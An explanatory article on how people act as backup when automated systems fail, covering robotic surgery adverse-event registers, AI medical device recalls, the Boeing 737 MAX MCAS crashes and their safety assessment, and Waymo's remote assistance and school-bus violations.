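Surgeons using a robot can see much more than the Therac-25's operators could. A surgeon sits at a console with a magnified three-dimensional view and moves hand controls, and robotic arms reproduce the movements with tiny instruments inside the patient. Leveson also worked on the broadest early study of how these machines fail, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016). It used language-processing software to extract reports from MAUDE, the FDA's public register of suspected device problems, and found 10,624 for 2000 to 2013. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period, or about 164 for each report. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions.

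| Type of failure | Reports | Share of all reports | Reports of injury or death | Conversions to another technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 120 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 10.5% | 193 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 10.1% | 54 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 24 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 2.6% | 18 | 145 |

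Some reports appear in more than one row. Nearly half of all reports concerned other technical faults, such as damaged cables, and very few of these involved an injury.

Surgical teams restarted the robot in 3.1 percent of all reports, converted to another technique in 7.3 percent and rescheduled the operation in 2.5 percent. Converting means removing the robot and finishing by ordinary keyhole surgery (laparoscopy) or through a larger cut. System errors and video problems made up only 7 percent of reports but led to 59 percent of conversions. About 5 percent of these reports involved an injury or death, compared with 17 percent of reports of arcing, which can burn tissue before anyone notices. A system error occurs when the robot's safety mechanisms detect a fault that requires restarting the robot or ending the robotic procedure, so the surgeon knows about it and usually has time to respond.

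If a surgical robot fails, the surgeon can act as the backup by converting to surgery without it. The surgeon has been doing the operation and knows how far it has got. Ordinary surgical instruments don't depend on the robot's software, motors or camera, so whatever disabled the robot is unlikely to disable them too.

The team still has to move the robot out of the way. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where the surgeon or anaesthetist says "Emergency undock" and each member of the team carries out an assigned task. Practice on a mannequin cut the time from 3 minutes to 40 seconds. If a patient is bleeding heavily, that difference could decide whether they survive. Conversion also requires surgeons to stay skilled at operating without the robot, which may become harder as robotic operations replace the ones they used to practise on.

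Series from individual hospitals, which count every operation, suggest that the fallback usually works. In *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* (2024), the robot malfunctioned in 10 of 295 operations. Surgeons completed all 295, converting only three, mostly because of difficult anatomy. *Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy Performed with the Novel Surgical Robotic Platform Hugo™ RAS* (2024) reports 17 system errors in 132 operations. One error required a full restart, in an operation that took more than six hours. Eight of the errors occurred in the first nine operations.

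Surgeons don't always convert from robotic surgery to another method when they should. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a heart or chest operation in which an electronic part failed and the robot could not recover. The surgeon chose to operate the camera by hand instead of converting. The procedure became very long, the gas that held the operating space open leaked away, and the patient was injured. Poor training in handling such faults may have contributed.

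### What the registers leave out

MAUDE reports do not establish what caused the harm. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports made before 2013. Half attributed the death to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7 percent to mistakes by staff, while almost a third gave no usable cause. Device malfunctions were much more common in the injury reports they reviewed, appearing in 62 percent.

The register also misses many events. It contained about one malfunction per 200 procedures, while hospitals that published their own figures averaged about one in 33. *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* (Ogihara, Omata and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rate at a Tokyo hospital, with problems in 15 of 544 operations. Manufacturers and distributors filed 98 percent of the MAUDE reports, so changes in how they report can look like changes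 in safety. From 2006 to 2013, annual reports rose about 32-fold while procedures rose tenfold, yet deaths and injuries per procedure stayed roughly level from 2007. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that part of the rise in reports came from a manufacturer's new reporting practice in 2012 and from publicity the following year.

The register also cannot show whether robotic surgery is safer than ordinary surgery, because it has no matching count of operations done without robots. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) cites complication rates for prostate removal of 7.8 percent with a robot, 11.1 percent with ordinary keyhole surgery and 17.9 percent with open surgery. Surgeons may choose open surgery for harder cases, which would explain some of the robot's advantage.

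More recent register studies cover orthopaedic robots, which guide a saw or drill according to a plan. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, analysed 521 MAUDE reports on hip replacements from 2017 to 2021. Surgeons abandoned the robot in 71 cases, most often because of software failures, and no operation had to be cancelled. Where reports mentioned a delay, it averaged 18 minutes. But in 18 reports the cutting tool went outside the boundary the robot should have enforced, and in 11 the hip socket sat deeper or shallower than the software displayed. In those 11 cases, surgeons could not have relied on the robot to stop, because its software had not detected the error.

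Rowe and Rowe (2026), in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, found more of these silent errors among 140 reports. Eight of the 15 reports on one navigation system described a result that differed from the display, with no error message. Eleven reports on another system concerned a missing alert that should have appeared when a planned cut risked notching and weakening the thigh bone. In one case, the surgeon made the cut and then smoothed the bone by hand. An alert that sometimes fails to appear may be worse than no alert if surgeons take its absence to mean that the plan is safe.

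### TruDi: a display inside the skull

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its distributor Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, compares reports from before and after the change. The FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury during the system's first three years or so on the market, when it didn't use machine learning. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

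Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one, a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. They are suing and allege that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to the injuries. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

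The reports went from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, roughly a ninefold rise. Chance is not a plausible explanation, but growth in use and reporting could be. Nobody has published the number of TruDi operations before and after the change. If use and reports per operation had each tripled, as reports per operation did for surgical robots between 2006 and 2013, the count would have risen ninefold without any change in the device. Rapid growth is common in this field. *Robot-associated inpatient hospital activity in Germany, 2019–2025* (Mojica Crespo, 2026) reports a 3.78-fold rise in hospital cases involving surgical robots over that period. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and a lawsuit or news story can prompt more.

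Injuries are harder to overlook than malfunctions, so their number should depend less on reporting habits, but there are too few to compare the two periods reliably. Even if surgeons had used TruDi equally often throughout, one injury in three years and ten in the next four would be statistically compatible with anything from almost no increase in risk to an increase of several hundredfold. The two stroke cases involved the same surgeon, so they are not fully independent evidence about the device.

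It is also unclear how the AI would have caused these errors. Acclarent said it identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Tracking the instrument is a separate task, which a navigation system must do with or without machine learning. A wrong position could therefore come from the older tracking system, from a poor match between the patient and the scan, or from an effect of the new software on either. Investigators would need the system's logs and the number of operations performed with each software version to tell these causes apart. Comparing hospitals that used the old and new versions during the same months would be better still, because publicity would affect both groups.

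Whatever the cause, a surgeon would have had difficulty noticing such an error. An endoscope shows the surface in front of the instrument but not how much bone lies between its tip and the carotid artery. The surgeon relies on the display for that, and has little to check it against. Touching a known landmark is a useful test of the display, but it may be accurate there and several millimetres off deeper in. The tracker can also shift after the test. A new scan during the operation would provide an independent check, but it would take time and expose the patient to radiation. According to a court filing in one of the stroke cases, the patient's lawyer said the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

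Knee surgeons can check for errors more easily, at least after the bone is cut. In one of the Australian reports, the robot's plan was to remove 9.5 millimetres of bone, but the surgeon measured the removed piece at 13 millimetres. In sinus surgery, bleeding may be the first independent sign that the displayed position is wrong. Conversion doesn't help here either, because a surgeon has no reason to stop using a display that seems correct.

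### Recalls of AI devices

When clinicians can't detect an error during treatment, patients depend more on testing before sale and on recalls afterwards. The FDA has authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI, most of which analyse medical images. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which may contain no AI. The maker usually doesn't have to test the new device on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) points out that chains of such comparisons can carry gaps in the evidence from one product to the next.

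In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that the US health department could not confirm the study's numbers.

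Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one problem could account for several of the 182 recalls. The 43 percent is hard to interpret because a device authorised in early 2024 had no time to have a late recall. Their survival analysis allows for this by following each device only as long as the records permit. In this analysis, 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year, and about 3.1 percent more had their first recall over the next two years combined. The annual risk was therefore about twice as high in the first year as in the next two.

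Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this link look less certain. Among 903 devices, makers recalled 7.8 percent of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with missing information about such studies had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Devices that combined software with hardware had more than four times the recall risk of software alone.

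The most common type of problem reported for the recalled devices was that people had not used the device as its maker expected. This was reported for 12 of the 43 devices, one more than software faults. The cause can be a careless user or a confusing design, and the maker has an interest in which one is blamed. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to "user confusion" and to problems with how the data were displayed.

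## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots as the backup for a hidden function

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 went down near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, alarms went off and the controls grew heavy, but the pilots had only minutes to work out why. When the aircraft entered service, its flight manual and pilot training did not mention MCAS.

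### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), these engines tend to push the nose up. If the angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. US rules require the control column to become harder to pull as an aircraft approaches a stall. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, the MAX's column would have felt lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this.

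MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally pitch the aircraft with the elevators, hinged surfaces on the back of the stabilizer that follow the control column. To avoid holding the column with constant force, they "trim" the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer with electric switches. MCAS trimmed the nose down if the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. Once the angle fell, it trimmed back.

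MCAS followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. On the fatal flights, an angle-of-attack sensor gave false readings, and MCAS responded to them as its programmers had intended. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS during a normal climb.

Pilots could stop MCAS at any time by using their trim switches. But MCAS reset when they released the switches, and it trimmed the nose down again five seconds later if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. Each command moved the stabilizer further, whatever its position. If the pilots reversed only part of each movement, the rest added up until the elevators could no longer raise the nose. To stop MCAS for good, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. They then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

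### Three flights with the same kind of fault

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's reading compared with the right | About 21° higher | About 21° higher | About 59° higher |
| Information available to the crew | Left sensor just replaced; nothing on MCAS | Log entry about speed and altitude warnings; nothing on MCAS | Revised procedure for false sensor readings |
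| Use of the cutout switches | After at least three nose-down movements | None | After the second movement, with the nose still trimmed down; later reversed |
| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft. On 28 October 2018, after repeated trouble with the captain's speed and altitude displays, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees because of an earlier repair. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, could not establish that the engineer had successfully tested the new sensor. Photographs offered as proof of the test showed a different aircraft.

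Flight 043 left for Jakarta that evening. At lift-off the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and it continued for the whole 96-minute flight. The captain knew about the new sensor. He compared the displays, found that his were wrong and gave control to the first officer. As he looked down for the checklist handbook, an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat told him the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain concluded that the stabilizer was running away and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. He later turned the motor back on, saw the movements resume almost immediately, and switched it off again.

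The South China Morning Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Boeing 737 MAX 8* credits the off-duty pilot with diagnosing the fault, but according to KNKT, he noticed the dive and the captain made the diagnosis. He didn't have to hold the controls or find a checklist, so he could watch the flight path while the others were busy.

The captain continued to Jakarta, a decision that KNKT calls highly unusual. In the aircraft's log he reported a warning light and disagreements in the speed and altitude displays, but not the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer or the cutout. An engineer flushed the air-pressure lines that feed the displays and released the aircraft for the next flight with the misaligned sensor still in place.

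On flight 610 the next morning, the stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. The captain asked the first officer to perform the memory steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not, and he began reading the checklist more than three and a half minutes later. The checklist would have helped little, because it required the crew to compare airspeeds in stable, trimmed flight, which they could not achieve. Its threshold for distrusting the airspeed readings was a difference of more than 20 knots, and theirs differed by about 15.

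MCAS first activated when the flaps were fully retracted. The crew soon extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, but nothing suggests they knew this. After they retracted the flaps a second time, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it each time and held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too little and had to pull harder and harder on the column. The force reached 103 pounds, well above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for brief two-handed use, and the aircraft kept descending.

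Nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The change added a description of the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and an instruction to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The crew of Ethiopian 302 therefore had information that neither Lion Air crew had been given, but some of their instruments were misleading. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the captain's airspeed display dropped from 170 to 156 knots while a guidance bar moved to 10 degrees below the horizon. The first officer's display remained correct.

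The Ethiopian captain partly countered the first nose-down movement and fully countered the second. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim while the nose was still trimmed down. KNKT, summarising Ethiopia's preliminary findings, reports that the crew found manual trim was not working. They had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight data recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which means the motor was back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived.

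Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. Ethiopia's final report, as quoted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, names repeated MCAS commands caused by a false sensor reading as the most probable cause. The NTSB (2023), the US accident investigator, objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. The two views are compatible. A crew that trimmed fully before cutting out the motor would have had a much better chance of survival, but the design made survival depend on the crew taking these steps in the right order while alarms were going off.

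### Severity classes and fault trees

Manufacturers classify each possible failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people on board. The more severe the effect, the less likely the failure must be. The industry commonly uses these four classes:

| Class | Effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly less safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
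| Major | Significantly less safety margin or significantly more work | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | So much work or distress that the crew cannot be relied on to perform accurately | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. KNKT describes an older FAA scheme with three classes and a limit of 10⁻⁷ for major failures. Under either scheme, classifying a failure as major instead of catastrophic relaxes the limit at least a hundredfold.

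Engineers draw a fault tree to check a design against its limit. They put the unwanted event at the top and work down through the faults that could cause it. If any one of several faults would cause the event, they join the faults with an OR gate and add their probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. If several faults must occur together, they use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities if the faults are independent.

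Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor begins to read far too high once in 200,000 flight hours, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If MCAS relies on one sensor, a false activation is just as likely. That is within the 10⁻⁵ limit for a major failure but 5,000 times the 10⁻⁹ limit for a catastrophic one. If MCAS requires two independent sensors to agree, both must fail in the same hour to cause a false activation. The probability is then at most (5 × 10⁻⁶)², or 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, well within the catastrophic limit.

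The second sensor helps much less if both can fail for the same reason. If one false reading in a hundred came from a shared cause, such as a workshop that miscalibrated both sensors, that alone would contribute 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times the catastrophic limit. Also, when two sensors disagree, comparing them does not show which is wrong. A function that must keep working after a sensor fault therefore needs a third, so that it can use the two readings that agree. MCAS needs only two because it can switch off when they disagree. The column may then feel too light near a stall, but airliners rarely fly that close to one.

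### How pilots lowered the severity rating

Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, lists the assumptions behind this rating. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabilizer's movement, counter it with normal use of the controls and immediately trim away the extra force. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the runaway stabilizer procedure, which they were supposed to know by heart. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

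The assumed pilot reaction made the failure seem less severe. This raised the probability of failure that was permitted, which made a single sensor easier to justify. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because engineers must assume that any single part can fail. The pilots were effectively the second safeguard, but Boeing's rating didn't include a failure rate for them.

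At the illustrative rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ false activations per hour, crews could fail to recover from only one in 5,000 if crashes were to stay within 10⁻⁹ per hour. Two of the three crews known to have faced the fault crashed. If the true failure rate had been one in 5,000, the chance of at least two crashes in three cases would have been about one in 8 million. Other crews might have recovered without anyone recording it, but there would have to be thousands of such recoveries for the failure rate to be that low.

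Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column grow heavier. But it didn't simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots got no stick shaker and no warnings about speed or altitude. These omissions matter to the rating, because whether a failure is rated major or hazardous depends on whether the crew can still be relied on.

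In March 2016, Boeing increased how far a single MCAS command could move the stabilizer, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, but kept the hazard rating. It had rated the larger low-speed movement as minor in the simulator, and it considered high speed, where the limit had barely changed, the critical case. Boeing had also concluded that pilots could return to level flight with the control column alone. The FAA later found that repeated MCAS commands could put the stabilizer so far out of trim that the elevators could not compensate.

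The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the captain of flight 043 did not cut out the motor until more than two minutes after reporting a problem by radio. A joint FAA and industry study had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop ways of testing assumptions about pilots and to require cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first.

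### What changed before the MAX returned

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared its return in November 2020, after Boeing had made several changes:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and using the trim switches no longer resets it.
- A limit on stabilizer movement leaves the pilots enough elevator control to fly with the column alone.
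- The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands and can shut down false ones.

The last change addressed a computer fault that the FAA considered extremely remote. Boeing still had to fix it, because the original design relied on the pilots responding in time. The FAA now required that safety not depend on how quickly the crew completed an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. Pilots remained a safeguard, but they would have more time and a smaller problem to deal with.

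The FAA also required new pilot training, eight new or revised procedures, and tests of both sensors on every aircraft. Boeing fixed the AOA DISAGREE warning, which should have appeared whenever the two sensors differed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display, and Lion Air had not. KNKT thinks the crew of flight 043 would most likely have reported the warning had it appeared. The maintenance procedure for that warning would then have revealed the misaligned sensor before flight 610 took off.

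### Rare failures and fading skills

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but still leave people the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. When little happens, even motivated observers lose concentration within about half an hour. Taking over requires unusual skill because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator has had little practice and may not know what the system has just been doing. Bainbridge therefore thought the most reliable automation might need the greatest investment in training.

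The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of the FAA and the aviation industry, studied 26 accidents involving automation and reported that pilots used to autopilots had let their basic manual skills erode, according to the magazine Wings. Researchers have since measured this type of loss among doctors who use AI.

Bainbridge's argument explains only part of what happened on the MAX. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand, and the captain of flight 610 held his altitude through repeated activations. The first officer's difficulty with a rarely used checklist fits the argument better, although his training records had already shown a similar weakness. Neither pilot could have learned about MCAS from more practice at hand flying, and it was missing from the manual. They could have learned about it from simulator practice with this fault, but Boeing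 would first have had to recognise that pilots needed that training.

Pilots also cope with many malfunctions. The working group estimated that crews deal with a malfunction on about one in five normal flights. The estimate comes from safety audits in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record problems and how the crew handles them. Because the audits include uneventful flights, they can show how often crews face malfunctions.

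One malfunction in every five flights equals 200,000 per million flights. Even if mishandled malfunctions had accounted for the whole 2022 fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, crews would have failed in only about one malfunction in 1.8 million. Many malfunctions are minor, and the aircraft would have landed safely if the crew had done nothing, so pilots did not prevent a crash in every case. *Automation Vulnerabilities* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports the working group's finding that pilots routinely handle difficult tasks, but that the most demanding situations still increase their workload significantly.

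Boeing's records of stick shaker (stall warning) activations, which KNKT reproduces, offer a closer comparison. They list 30 flights from 2001 to 2018. Twenty-one returned to the departure airport, three diverted, five continued to their destinations, and the crew's decision on the remaining flight is unknown. Flight 043 was the only MAX on the list. The other 29 aircraft had no MCAS to push the nose down in response to a false reading.

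## Robotaxis and remote assistance: Waymo and Cruise

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in more than a dozen US cities. Waymo rates its system at SAE Level 4, which means the car must handle its own failures and reach a safe stop without a driver. People still help through remote assistance. When the software can't interpret a scene, the car sends a question to an agent in an office, who looks at the car's camera images and replies with information or advice. The software takes the reply into account but still does all the steering and braking.

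A few agents can serve many cars this way, because most cars need no help most of the time. But the agent starts each request without context. The captain of Lion Air 043 knew his aircraft had a new sensor, while a remote agent may know nothing about a street until the request arrives.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, uses video to reconstruct what happened next. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school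 bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Another car followed it, and nobody was hurt.

This was a false override, because the car was right to wait and a person's answer led it to do the wrong thing. A "yes" would have left the car standing still, so on this occasion asking could only make the street less safe. Waymo still has a reason to ask, since a car that waited for every parked school bus with its lights off would block traffic, and an agent can usually resolve the question in seconds.

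The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent said no. The prompt combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a "no" to either one releases the car. If agents can answer only yes or no, they can't report that the picture is unclear. Waymo could let agents keep a car waiting but not release it while the car's cameras show a stop arm. It could also require a second agent to agree before the car moves, although two people looking at the same poor image may well make the same mistake.

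The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had asked about this arrangement nearly six weeks earlier. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an agent could use to decide that a car may proceed.

### Who answers, and how fast

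In 2026 Senator Edward Markey published the results of an inquiry into remote assistance at Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and other companies. None would disclose how often its agents intervene, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Only Waymo used agents overseas, and a substantial share of its agents had no US driving licence. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a significant number of them work in the Philippines. The delay between car and agent varied widely between companies, and each set its own limit for an unsafe delay.

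The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so bringing the work back to the US would not by itself have prevented that mistake. Unfamiliarity with American traffic law could still plausibly cause errors at school buses, which have unusual rules. The lack of figures on interventions is a bigger obstacle to judging the system, because nobody outside the companies can work out how often agents correct a car and how often they give it wrong guidance.

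A delay of a few seconds hardly matters when a car is standing still, but a car moving at 17 mph covers 25 feet a second. A Waymo car was travelling at that speed in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 when a nine-year-old girl ran into the road between two stopped cars. The car hit her, causing minor injuries. Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* reports Waymo's statement that its software braked to under 6 mph before contact. The remote agent became involved only after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

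Agents can also run out of time when too many cars need them at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them all takes a little over eight hours of work every hour, so ten agents are just enough. If every car asks a question every five minutes, the company needs 100. Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm, and that a backlog of requests had built up. Hundreds of cars stalled, and some got in the way of emergency vehicles.

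Emergency crews then have to step in. School Bus Fleet also describes an Austin police officer who had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo car. In April 2026, California adopted new rules, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to Sierra Daily News, the rules set standards for remote staff and allow local emergency officials to order robotaxis out of an area.

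### School buses: a fix and what came after

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses in Austin for months before the agent's mistake. The company explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. The feature worked as designed and no part had broken, but the change to the prediction software triggered the feature at the wrong moment.

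| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Software release that introduced the behaviour |
| 22 September | First case that Waymo traced to it |
| 5–17 November | Corrected software reaches the fleet in stages |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| 1, 11, 13 and 19 December | Further violations in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars, all already updated |
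| 12 January 2026 | The agent in Novi replies "No" |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 cars |

The 19 violations occurred before Waymo had finished updating its cars, although Wilson reports that all of them came after the update. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* places them between 19 August and 14 November, and the last cars received the update on 17 November. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers complained that five of the 19 had occurred after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Those five happened during the rollout, so the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

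The December violations are stronger evidence that the repair was incomplete. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes the first, on 1 December, when the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists the later ones. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. According to the district's transport director, quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, two or three more violations followed. The total reached 24 by mid-January.

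There was probably more than one cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour it had identified, in which cars stopped or slowed and then went on, but the transport director said some cars had not stopped at all. A wrong answer from the agent, like the one in January, could also let a car proceed however well the software ranked its priorities.

NHTSA is now examining whether the software update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified came after the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total confidential and that opening a query is not a finding of failure. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, but that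 period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can be cited only if a person or camera catches it. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, while Atlanta, where Education Week (2026) reports nine violations, relies more on people noticing them.

Waymo and its critics also disagree about how its cars compare with human drivers at school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that the November update had made them better than people. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives what he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate that they are perhaps ten times worse. Austin records a little over 7,000 violations a year by all vehicles, or about 190 a week over a 36-week school year. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 a week up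 to November, about 0.8 percent of that total. Koopman's estimate would be right if they made up about 0.08 percent of the traffic that meets school buses, but nobody has published their actual share.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road about eight hours each school day until the problem was solved, and Waymo refused. The company could argue that people would have made the same trips in cars that crash more often, but it had narrower options that would have kept most of its service running. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route them away from school buses.

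### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). California withdrew permission on 11 November 2026.

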